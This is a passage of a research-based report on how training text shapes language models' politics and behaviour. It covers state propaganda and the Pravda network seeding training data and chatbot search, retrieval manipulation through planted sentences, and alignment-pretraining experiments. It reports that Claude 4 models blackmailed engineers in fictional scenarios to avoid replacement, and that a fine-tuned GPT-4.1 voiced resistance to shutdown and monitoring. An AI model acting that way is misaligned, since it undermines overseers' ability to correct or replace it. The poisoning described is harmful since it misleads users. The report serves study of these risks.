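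However, contrary text does not fully protect a model. Zhang and colleagues shifted models towards false facts that reference works contradict, but the planted text made up 0.1% of all tokens. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, that would be 6.7 million of the short manifestos. Experiments on whether writing about AI shapes a model's behaviour have used an even larger share, about 1% of tokens.

The brand experiments also measured a much narrower effect than a change in outlook. The test questions were about the same two companies as the planted text, and Graf and colleagues did not check whether a model that favoured Boeing also became more favourable to other American manufacturers. A manifesto could change a model's answer to one question without affecting its general political position, or slightly influence many answers without measurably changing any of them.

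Fringe views on obscure subjects may be the exception. Hardly anyone has written for or against lunar elections, so a few hundred manifestos could make up most of the text on the subject. A model's answers about lunar elections could then depend heavily on what people like the pilot write, even if its answers about ordinary politics stayed the same.

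## How political and religious outlooks pass from text to model

A model's political answers depend partly on the text it learned from. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train a model on text with a known slant and compare its answers before and after. Other studies compare the politics of a corpus with the politics of a finished model, which shows a correlation but not a cause. Both kinds of study mostly cover governments, parties and policies, and provide only weak evidence about religion.

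### Training on partisan text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, ran an early experiment of this kind. They continued the pretraining of two 2019 models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, right-leaning or centrist text from either news outlets or Reddit. They first removed posts that a classifier judged hateful.

Before and after, they gave the models the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places respondents on two scales from −10 to 10, one for social values (liberal to conservative) and one for economic values (left to right). RoBERTa can only fill in missing words, so the researchers had it complete the sentence "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "disagree".

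Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. In the most striking case, training on left-leaning Reddit forums moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. The Reddit collections changed RoBERTa's social score by an average of 1.60 points, and the news collections by 0.64. Using more partisan text, or repeating it more often, did not push the model to either extreme.

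This test is causal because each version of a model started from the same point and only the extra text differed. But it differs greatly from ordinary pretraining, where partisan text is a small part of a huge mixture. Both models are also tiny by current standards, and neither had the post-training that chatbots get.

The slant also affected practical tasks, where it can be measured without a questionnaire. Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and political misinformation, and found small differences between them. The version trained on left-leaning news scored 90.2 on hate speech against LGBTQ people, compared with 88.4 for the version trained on right-leaning Reddit forums. On hate speech against white people, the Reddit version scored higher, at 86.9 compared with 85.1. The models also tended to miss more misinformation when it came from outlets with the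 same slant as their training data.

### Whether a model's politics match its corpus

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied models as their developers had trained them. They sampled documents from the training data of three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and had language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

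| Training data | Stage | Left- or right-leaning documents | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3) | Pretraining | 6.0% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3) | Midtraining | 4.9% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 4.5% | 2.3 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 6.2% | 2.6 |
| Example answers (Olmo 3) | Post-training | 2.6% | 6.3 |
| Better and worse answers (Olmo 3) | Post-training | 2.3% | 4.5 |

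The ratios may understate the lean, because in a test on news articles the labelling method found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones.

The researchers then compared corpora and models on eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and environmental protection. For each issue, they scored a corpus as

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

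so 300 documents for a policy and 100 against it would give 0.5. They scored the models on 239 statements from European voting advice websites. Each statement appeared in 72 versions, and a model answered each version 30 times. Across the pairs of models and datasets, the correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. The weakest was Pythia's, at 0.66, which was not statistically significant because the model gave so many unusable answers.

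Ceron and colleagues trained no models and describe their result as a correlation. The figure of 0.88 is weaker evidence than it appears, because each correlation rests on only eight points, one per issue. The four pretraining and midtraining corpora are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them. Falcon 2 would therefore probably match Olmo 3's corpus almost as well as its own, so the study cannot show that a model's political views come from its particular training data. Showing that would require a corpus with a clearly different political lean, which none of the four has.

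Developers filtered these corpora in quite different ways, yet the overall direction of the lean was the same on every issue. Its strength varied, especially on foreign policy and economic liberalism.

### Post-training and the trouble with questionnaires

A finished chatbot's political lean could also come from post-training. Olmo 3's post-training data contains less political text than its pretraining data, but the political text it does contain is much more one-sided. The example answers in the post-training data take a significantly stronger position than the pretraining corpora on five of the eight issues.

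The base model already leaned the same way as the finished one. Post-training made the lean stronger, but its correlation with the training data rose only slightly, from 0.91 to 0.96. This suggests that pretraining set the direction, at least in the one family of models for which Ceron and colleagues had data from every stage.

The effect of post-training is harder to measure, because the score depends on how consistently a model answers. A model that always agrees with a policy scores 1, and one that agrees half the time scores 0. Base models follow instructions poorly and often answer erratically, which pulls their scores towards 0 whatever they have learned. Some of the apparent increase may therefore come from the model learning to answer questions reliably, rather than from the politics of the post-training examples.

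Questionnaires have other weaknesses. Feng and colleagues list criticisms of the political compass test, including vague statements, an unclear scoring system and a bias towards libertarian results. The test also concentrates on Western debates, and its two scores cannot show that someone is liberal on one social issue and conservative on another. Ceron and colleagues reduced the problem of sensitivity to wording by asking each question in many ways. But a model's agreement with a bare statement may still be a poor guide to what it writes when a user asks for help with an essay or asks who runs a country.

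### State media in the training data

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked open questions instead. Their paper combines six studies, most of them on China, and they trained a model in only one.

They first searched CulturaX, an open corpus drawn largely from Common Crawl, for wording from Chinese state media. They compared its Chinese documents with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 199,000 articles from an official study app. Some 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64%, shared long stretches of wording with these articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

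Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest were elsewhere on the web, where others had presumably copied or quoted the official text, so a blocklist of state outlets would miss most of the documents.

To test for an effect, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on one of three sets of Chinese text:

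- news that the government had scripted
- other state-controlled news on the same topics and from the same dates
- random Chinese web pages, with no documents from the other two sets

They then gave each version ordinary post-training in English and asked it questions about China in Chinese. The version trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. All three sets had some effect, but the scripted news had the largest. The second set covered the same events as the scripted news, so subject matter alone does not explain the difference. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

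This is the strongest evidence here that slanted text can change a model's answers on politics, and that the change can survive at least some post-training. But Llama 2 was an easy case because it was trained on relatively little Chinese text, so a few thousand articles made up a much larger share of its Chinese data than they would for a model trained on plenty of it. The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much.

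The other studies look for the same pattern in commercial models, whose training data is secret. These models completed 3% to 10% of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media when given the first half, so the phrases were probably in their training data. GPT-3.5 also answered questions about Chinese politics more favourably in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer was which, chose the Chinese one as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time.

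Across 37 countries that each have a language spoken mostly within their borders, models described the government more favourably in that language where the press was less free. This is a correlation, and countries with less press freedom differ from the others in much besides their media. Messing, who co-wrote the paper, later repeated the audits with current models. He found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and how favourably the models described the government, and the models completed far more of the state-media phrases than the older ones had.

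Messing's results also show the limits of an explanation based on language. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, strongly favoured China in both English and Chinese. Its developer may have used more Chinese state text than other developers did, but it may also have trained the model to answer that way to satisfy Chinese regulators. An audit of the answers alone cannot distinguish between these causes.

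### Why state text has grown more prominent

Independent publishers are leaving the crawl while state outlets mostly stay in it. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb and FineWeb2 for pages from state-owned or state-funded media, including independent broadcasters such as the BBC. These pages made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each snapshot, but the share of them from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

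Most of the recent increase came when independent outlets blocked crawlers, which cut their page counts several-fold. Part of the increase depends on classification, because the figures apply 2025 labels to every year, and those labels count the American agency behind Voice of America as controlled. With 2022 labels, the proportion rose from 33% to 82%.

State media can make up a large share of the available text in smaller languages. It supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb2, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian. Over half of the Uyghur and Belarusian state media pages came from controlled outlets. Li and colleagues did not train a model on these pages, but Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence in languages like these, which are scarce in the training data and mostly confined to one country.

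### Propaganda written for chatbots

The Chinese articles were meant for human readers, but those of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, appear to be meant for language models. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model whose developers filtered out Russian state propaganda, the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to flood training data. Critics call this "LLM grooming".

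There is good evidence of intent elsewhere too. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under Western sanctions. One plan called for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, to influence search results and chatbots. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that material from the Pravda network had reached Common Crawl.

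It is unclear whether there is enough of this text to change a model. If each of the 3.6 million articles has 500 tokens and 5.5% of the articles survive filtering, the rate for comment pages in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, about 100 million tokens would remain. That is 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token corpus, which matches the lowest dose that shifted brand preferences in that paper's small models. But the planted text in that paper repeated a single preference, while the network's articles cover many news stories in dozens of languages.

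### Training and live search

A claim can reach a chatbot's answer by two routes. In training, text changes the model's parameters, and the effect lasts until further training changes them again. In live search, the chatbot looks up web pages when a user asks a question and adds passages from them to the model's input. This doesn't change the parameters, so a page stops affecting answers once it disappears.

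Much of the discussion of grooming mixes planting text in training data with planting it where chatbots will retrieve it. *LLM Grooming* (Danet, 2025) uses the term for both. The Pravda network became famous when the company NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data in its headline, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes refers to chatbots' "retrieved data".

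The distinction matters because very little text can change an answer that relies on live search. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes an experiment at Cornell University in which about 13 words in a retrieved page were often enough. The researchers added a sentence recommending a Mexican restaurant to a copy of a Reddit comment, without posting it online. An AI search agent then recommended the restaurant to a user who asked where to eat near Austin. The sentence worked best when its wording closely resembled the question.

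Political sources can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues gave four older models articles from state media and asked which country various disputed territories belong to. The answers moved towards the claims of the country the articles came from, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners.

### Seeding or thin coverage

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested the grooming claim on four popular chatbots. They object that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions and counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with those that repeated it. In their own audit, they collected 416 answers to 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site.

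Nearly all the citations came in response to narrow questions about stories that mainstream outlets had not covered, such as alleged biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The researchers conclude that the main cause is a "data void", a topic with little reliable text available. They argue that if the network had successfully groomed the chatbots, its sites should also have appeared in answers to broad questions.

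Later audits mostly support the importance of thin coverage and search settings:

- Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, found Russian state-attributed sources in 18% of 300 answers about the war in Ukraine, but only two links to the Pravda network. The share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view.
- Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers during Latvia's 2026 election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The figures did not rise before the vote, and the researchers mainly credit how the assistants retrieve pages.
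- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers each.

The difference between 5% and 70% is consistent with coverage mattering most, but the two audits also used different models and counted different things.

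Thin coverage and deliberate seeding can occur together, since someone who wants to influence chatbots can look for a neglected topic and publish on it. Alyukov and colleagues consider this unlikely for the Pravda network, which mostly republishes pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the same stories. But GDI warns that the sites covering neglected topics often exist to spread disinformation.

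These audits also provide little evidence about training, because they tested chatbots that could search the web. A model can repeat something it learned in training without citing any source. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini gave about two thirds of the false answers, but Copilot produced almost all the Pravda citations. Gemini's errors could have come from training data, other websites or fabrication. To find out, researchers could switch off search and compare models trained before and after the network began publishing in bulk.

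Live search is probably the easier route for someone like the harbour pilot. If a user asks a chatbot whether elections should follow the moon, *The Tidal Charter* may be the only page that addresses the question at length. The chatbot could cite it within days of publication, even if no developer trains a model on it.

### Religion, spirituality and conspiracy theories

None of these experiments trained a model on sermons, scripture or conspiracy theories and then tested its outlook. Waight and colleagues name religious denominations among the institutions that might influence models as states do, but did not test this. They did find signs of such influence outside state media in a small study of how models describe different countries' vaccination schedules.

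An institution's influence on a model should be strongest when it produces a great deal of text, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in the training data. Scripture in small languages fits that description well. In most FineWeb2 languages, over half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model might therefore give more religious answers in those languages than in English, but so might the people who speak them, so comparing languages would not settle the cause. A better test would be to continue a model's pretraining on religious text, with secular text on the same subjects as a control.

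Religion and politics may also be hard to separate. Ceron and colleagues found that Christianity was one of the topics more typical of right-leaning documents. Filtering out devotional writing could therefore change a corpus's political balance, and training a model on more devotional writing might shift its output on taxation or guns as well as on faith.

For conspiracy theories, the closest evidence comes from the audits' questions about secret laboratories and similar stories. The answers show that a chatbot can repeat a particular claim it finds online, but not whether reading many such claims would change a model's outlook by making it more inclined to suspect hidden plots in general.

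Spiral manifestos meet some of the conditions that Waight and colleagues describe. Many people publish them, and they share themes and phrases. But most of those that Lopez describes are in English, which has an enormous amount of other writing about consciousness and enlightenment. The manifestos' claims about AI are easier to study than their spiritual claims because researchers have already trained models on text about how AI systems behave.

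## How writing about AI shapes AI behaviour

A spiral manifesto is about AI, the role a developer later asks the model to play, while *The Tidal Charter* is about the moon. If a prompt to a base model begins "You are an AI assistant", the model continues in whatever way its training data makes likely for an AI assistant. Writing about AI could therefore affect a chatbot's behaviour more than an equal amount of writing about tides or elections.

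Many novels, news stories and research papers describe AI systems that deceive people, gather power or resist shutdown. In March 2025 Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that training on such text might make models behave the same way. Turner called this self-fulfilling misalignment. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

The idea is contested. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner says it is still "pretty hypothetical". Some critics think people should stop publishing scenarios about dangerous AI because of this possible effect, and AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* responds to them.

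### Four versions of one model

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test. It compares four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then midtrained on another 50 billion. The baseline model was trained on ordinary web text, including documents about AI. For the second model, a keyword filter removed most of those documents. The third and fourth models were trained on the same text as the baseline, plus AI-written documents that made up about 1% of the data. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

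These added documents were written as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots. In each one, an AI system faced a difficult choice, and the text explained why it chose one option over the other.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI system's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from texts about AI safety. For each of the 2,671 scenarios based on articles and podcasts, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each kind. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they show whether the effect extends to new scenarios.

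The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, in per cent. For the last two columns, the prompt included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training data | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, matched | After post-training, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| AI text removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
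| Misaligned AI added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Aligned AI added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |

Before post-training, the documents about well-behaved AI had the largest effect, cutting misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on the matched questions and from 40% to 6% on the held-out ones. Removing text about AI lowered the rates less, to 31% and 22%.

The documents about misbehaving AI had a much weaker effect. They raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the matched questions and left it at 40% on the held-out ones. Random guessing would score 50%, so the 51% could reflect greater uncertainty about what an AI system would do rather than a stronger tendency to misbehave.

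The held-out questions are fairly similar to the others. The same model wrote them, in the same format and on similar subjects, and the right answer is usually obvious. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The added documents barely changed the models' answers to a standard personality questionnaire, so their effect may be fairly narrow. Because pretraining is expensive, Tice and colleagues trained each version only once.

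### The surprise after post-training

All four models then received the same post-training, on about 2.15 million example conversations followed by roughly 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI kept its advantage, making misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. Post-training did not improve its rate, which rose from 9% to 13% when it was given no instruction about how to behave. Tice and colleagues suggest that the safety examples in post-training were a poor match for the test, since they mostly taught the model to refuse harmful requests rather than to avoid deception or power-seeking.

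Unexpectedly, the model trained on text about misaligned AI now did better than the baseline, at 21%. Tice and colleagues point to a possible explanation in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which found that offensive training text can make a model easier to correct.

Li, Chen and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on the C4 corpus and added between 0% and 25% of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They then tried to make the models less offensive in several ways. One was steering, which finds the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to toxic language and pushes the model away from it as it writes. These are average toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of their two tests:

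| Correction | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on 4chan text made the uncorrected model more toxic, but it made every correction work better. With steering, the benefit was greatest when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan, and it shrank at higher percentages.

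The proposed reason is that a model represents a common concept more distinctly than a rare one. A model has to store more concepts than it has separate dimensions for, so their directions overlap. If each concept i has a direction vᵢ of length 1, then

entanglement of i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other concept j

If toxicity overlaps with some harmless concept by 0.8, pushing the model ten units away from toxicity also moves it eight units along the harmless concept. With an overlap of 0.3, it moves three. In a tiny model built for the purpose, Li and colleagues found that such entanglement fell as a rare pattern became more common in the training data. Steering still had side effects in the larger models. At full strength, it made the model trained on 4chan noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text.

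This explanation fits Tice and colleagues' result only loosely. A clearer concept of misalignment should help post-training only if that training teaches the model to avoid misalignment, and theirs mostly taught other things. The model had also begun to make misaligned choices less often during midtraining, while it was still being trained on documents about misbehaving AI, and the researchers could not explain why. The result may also be partly due to chance, since it comes from a single training run.

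### The same documents near the end of training

Tice and colleagues also trained versions that read the added documents only during midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens of training after it. These versions saw about 500 million tokens of such documents, around 0.1% of all their training text and a tenth of what the original versions saw. The figures are again percentages of misaligned choices on the matched questions:

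| When the documents were added | Aligned AI, base | Aligned AI, post-trained | Misaligned AI, base | Misaligned AI, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.7 | 33.5 | 44.7 | 33.5 |
| Throughout | 9.2 | 9.3 | 50.8 | 20.9 |
| Midtraining only | 6.0 | 13.8 | 67.2 | 42.3 |
| Last billion tokens | 0.9 | 9.4 | 73.5 | 42.6 |

Documents added late in training moved the base models further in both directions. A rate of 74% is too high for guessing to explain, so this is the study's best evidence that training on text about misaligned AI can make a model choose misaligned actions. The surprising benefit after post-training also disappeared, since both late versions ended up worse than the baseline. Whether text about misaligned AI helps or harms a finished model may therefore depend on when in training the model sees it.

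Another 728 million tokens of harmless fine-tuning, on Python code and multiple-choice questions, left the rates roughly unchanged. But fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice made all four main models broadly misaligned, including the one trained on text about well-behaved AI.

### Larger models and more realistic tests

In March 2026 OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* repeated part of the experiment on a model similar to its reasoning model o4-mini. One version was trained on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI, another on the same amount of their documents about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three were then trained extensively in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but were given no safety training, which might have hidden differences between them.

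On the two-choice questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. The gaps mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. In five of seven chat tests, the version trained on text about aligned AI behaved much like the one trained on text about misaligned AI. The first did better in a test of whether the model would blackmail someone, and the second did better in a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. On tasks where the model acts over many steps, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

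OpenAI suggests that any text about alignment failures makes the subject more prominent to the model, however the story ends, and that the model then learns good behaviour more easily. This explanation would also fit the odd result in the smaller models, but it fits poorly with the simplest version of Turner's hypothesis, in which a model copies the characters it reads about.

Anthropic's findings give the hypothesis more support. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being replaced. The models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, and none of it involved using tools. The researchers think that in this unfamiliar setting the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI behaves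 in such stories. In one related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

They then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of new stories about AI systems that behave well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but the model misbehaved significantly less in blackmail scenarios. Training on a larger set that combined stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. These results show that text about AI can change what a large model does as well as how it answers questions. The results do not show that science fiction caused the blackmail, because stories about well-behaved AI could reduce it whatever the cause.

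Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, help explain why results vary so much. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, and trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and the lowest price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This figure dropped to 13% if just 164 of the fine-tuning examples favoured a cheaper crew over the one the charter required.

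In conversation, that second model still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as the first. A few examples of conduct had outweighed a large body of description in shaping how the model acted, but had not changed what it said about itself. Similarly, a model trained on spiral manifestos could talk about its awakening without acting any differently, so researchers would need to test what it says and what it does separately.

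### From misaligned AI to sentient AI

The most obvious obstacle to applying these results to the manifestos is the amount of text. The 1% in Tice and colleagues' main experiment was 5.5 billion tokens, or about 3.7 million manifestos of 1,500 tokens each. Nobody has measured the manifestos' share of a corpus, but in the earlier example, 1,000 accounts supplied 0.00004%, and a thousand times as many would supply only 0.04%. Late training needs much less text, but developers choose it more carefully.

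A text's share of the writing about AI may matter more than its share of the whole corpus, because a model would draw on that writing when it acts as an AI assistant. But there is a lot of it. Tice and colleagues' keyword filter flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data. Much of this is technical or mentions AI only in passing, and nobody knows how much describes how chatbots behave. A few thousand manifestos would be a small part of the writing about chatbot behaviour on any plausible estimate.

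The added documents also differed in theme, since they described the dilemmas in the test, while most spiral manifestos dwell on awakening and inner life. Tice and colleagues also tried more general portraits of AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. These stories had far less effect than the targeted documents, although one set had more tokens than the late-stage document sets. Perhaps too much of the fiction was plot and scenery, or perhaps small models cannot apply its lessons to high-stakes decisions. Anthropic's stories did help a larger model. Among the spiral texts, the tracts on AI rights come closest to the tested scenarios, because they call for continuity and a right to refuse, and some scenarios involve avoiding shutdown.

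Claims about what AI is like can still shift a model's values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 documents asserting that helpful and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on question-and-answer pairs with a similar message. The comparison favoured the documents because they contained about 27 times as many training tokens. The difference in scores disappeared after the model trained on 5,000 examples of unrelated instructions, far fewer than commercial chatbots are trained on.

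Text about one AI character may not affect another. Tice and colleagues wrote stories about a virtuous being with a made-up name, and the model made fewer misaligned choices than the baseline when they asked it to act as that being. This result and the effect of Claude's name in Anthropic's scenarios suggest that a model can associate different behaviour with different characters. Spiral manifestos might then make the spiral persona easier to elicit for users who already use its vocabulary, without changing the ordinary assistant much, though no study has tested this.

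The closest evidence on text about AI sentience comes from fine-tuning. *Consciousness Cluster* fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to claim that it is conscious. The model then expressed sadness about shutdown, dislike of having its reasoning monitored, and a desire for autonomy and lasting memory, although none of these preferences appeared in the fine-tuning text. They resemble the demands in the tracts on AI rights. The shifts were weaker in two open models. Prompting GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious had a much stronger effect than fine-tuning.

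*When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes experiments with text that emphasised autonomy, inner perception and self-preservation without explicitly claiming consciousness, which makes it even closer to the manifestos. The experiments measured how the models conducted a dialogue, including whether they committed to an answer or gave in to a user's opinion. These traits did not change together, and the pattern depended on the model. A manifesto's effect could therefore differ between companies' chatbots.

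In both studies, the claims were the focus of a separate round of training, not a few pages scattered through a corpus. Finished models also seem to deny being conscious by default. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) reports that models from three families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, generally did not claim to be conscious, and that measurements of their internal activity gave no clear sign that the denials were untruthful. Writing about robots with feelings has been common on the web for decades, and it evidently doesn't prevent developers from producing a model that denies having feelings.

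Two-choice questions would be a poor way to test the effect of manifestos. Lopez's users met the spiral persona in long, open-ended conversations, and a model could choose the right action in every scenario and still drift into that persona after an hour of talk about consciousness. A direct experiment would add manifestos to pretraining data in several amounts, with equal amounts of other writing about AI as a control, and then test the models in long conversations as well as on tasks.

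An experiment with manifestos could also borrow a precaution from *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), which trained models on five different ideas of what they are, using 1,200 short dialogues for each. The study removed every statement about preferences, intentions or consciousness from the dialogues, so any such statement the models made later could not have been copied from them. The manifesto experiment could, for example, remove all mention of shutdown and then ask the model about it.

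### Removing text about AI or adding good examples

A developer who worries about such text can filter it out or add better examples. Tice and colleagues' filter was deliberately broad. It dropped any document that named a leading AI company or used a term such as "LLM", and any that combined a word like "robot" or "AI" with one from a list of negative terms, such as "kills" or "dangerous". That list also included "consciousness", so the filter would remove nearly every spiral manifesto that mentions AI, as well as a philosopher's paper on machine consciousness. Because the filter dropped whole documents, a single footnote thanking OpenAI would remove all of the harbour pilot's *The Tidal Charter*.

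The filter wrongly flagged some documents, including a report on a public discussion of military ethics and a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a course on networking. Even so, the filtered model averaged 48% on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49% without filtering. A bigger drawback is that filtering has to happen before pretraining, so developers must train a new model each time they change the filter. Training one model of this size cost about $35,000, and the largest commercial models cost far more.

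Ideas about consciousness would be even harder to remove than mentions of AI. A commenter on the LessWrong post *pretraining an llm without mentions of consciousness* argues that a filter strict enough to remove all such ideas would substantially change the training data, while a lighter one would leave too many in.

Adding examples worked better than filtering in Tice and colleagues' tests and is more flexible, because a developer can do it at the end of training. A billion tokens of the added documents cost about $500 to generate, and the versions given them only at the end needed half that many. Adding documents reduced ability somewhat more than filtering did, with average benchmark scores of 45% to 47%. The version trained on the documents throughout lost 11 points on both school science and practical reasoning, though some of that may be random variation between training runs.

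Filtering brought little extra benefit when documents about aligned AI were also added. When the documents were added throughout training, filtering lowered the finished model's rate of misaligned choices from 9.3% to 7.3%. When they were added only at the end, the filtered model did slightly worse than the unfiltered one. Li and colleagues' results on toxic text suggest that a model that has never read about AI deception may also be worse at recognising it.

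The case for adding examples is weaker outside two-choice tests, given OpenAI's results. Documents also seem to work best alongside other training. Anthropic found that documents explaining a model's intended behaviour made later fine-tuning more effective at every scale it tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. The most efficient remedy Kutasov and colleagues found for blackmail and similar misbehaviour was 3 million tokens of chats in which the model gave users thoughtful advice about ethical dilemmas. Training on these chats cut the rate to about 1% on three tests of such misbehaviour.

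No one has tried either remedy against claims of sentience. A good example here would presumably be a sober account of what chatbots are and how little anyone knows about their inner lives, but developers would first have to agree on what it should say.

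## What happens when models learn from earlier models' text

A chatbot rewrote most of *The Tidal Charter*. If a crawler saves the page and the filters keep it, a later model will learn from it, and that model may then help someone else write a manifesto. The same thing can happen to any page people write with AI, and by one estimate such pages make up about a quarter of the longer pages on the web.

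Developers also create a shorter loop on purpose, by having language models rewrite web pages and training new models on the results. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) report in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* that one such project, Nemotron-CC, rephrased two trillion tokens. In their own tests, small models learned more from pages rewritten as maths problems, tables, question lists or tutorials than from the best ordinary web corpus they tried. Rewriting the harbour pilot's page in this way would probably preserve his tide tables but remove his refrain.

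### Model collapse

The best-known warning about training models on earlier models' text is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines model collapse as a process in which each generation of models learns from the previous one's output and represents the original data less accurately. Rare content disappears first. Later, the output has little variety and hardly resembles what the first model learned from.

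Chance alone can cause this. Suppose that 1% of a population holds a rare view, and someone draws 100 texts from that population at random. The probability that none of them contains the view is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

A model that exactly copied the frequencies in such a sample would give the view a probability of zero, so the view could never return in text drawn from that model. A view that survives the first draw has a similar chance of being lost in the next one. Overall, the chance that the view is lost is about 53% within two rounds and over 80% within ten.

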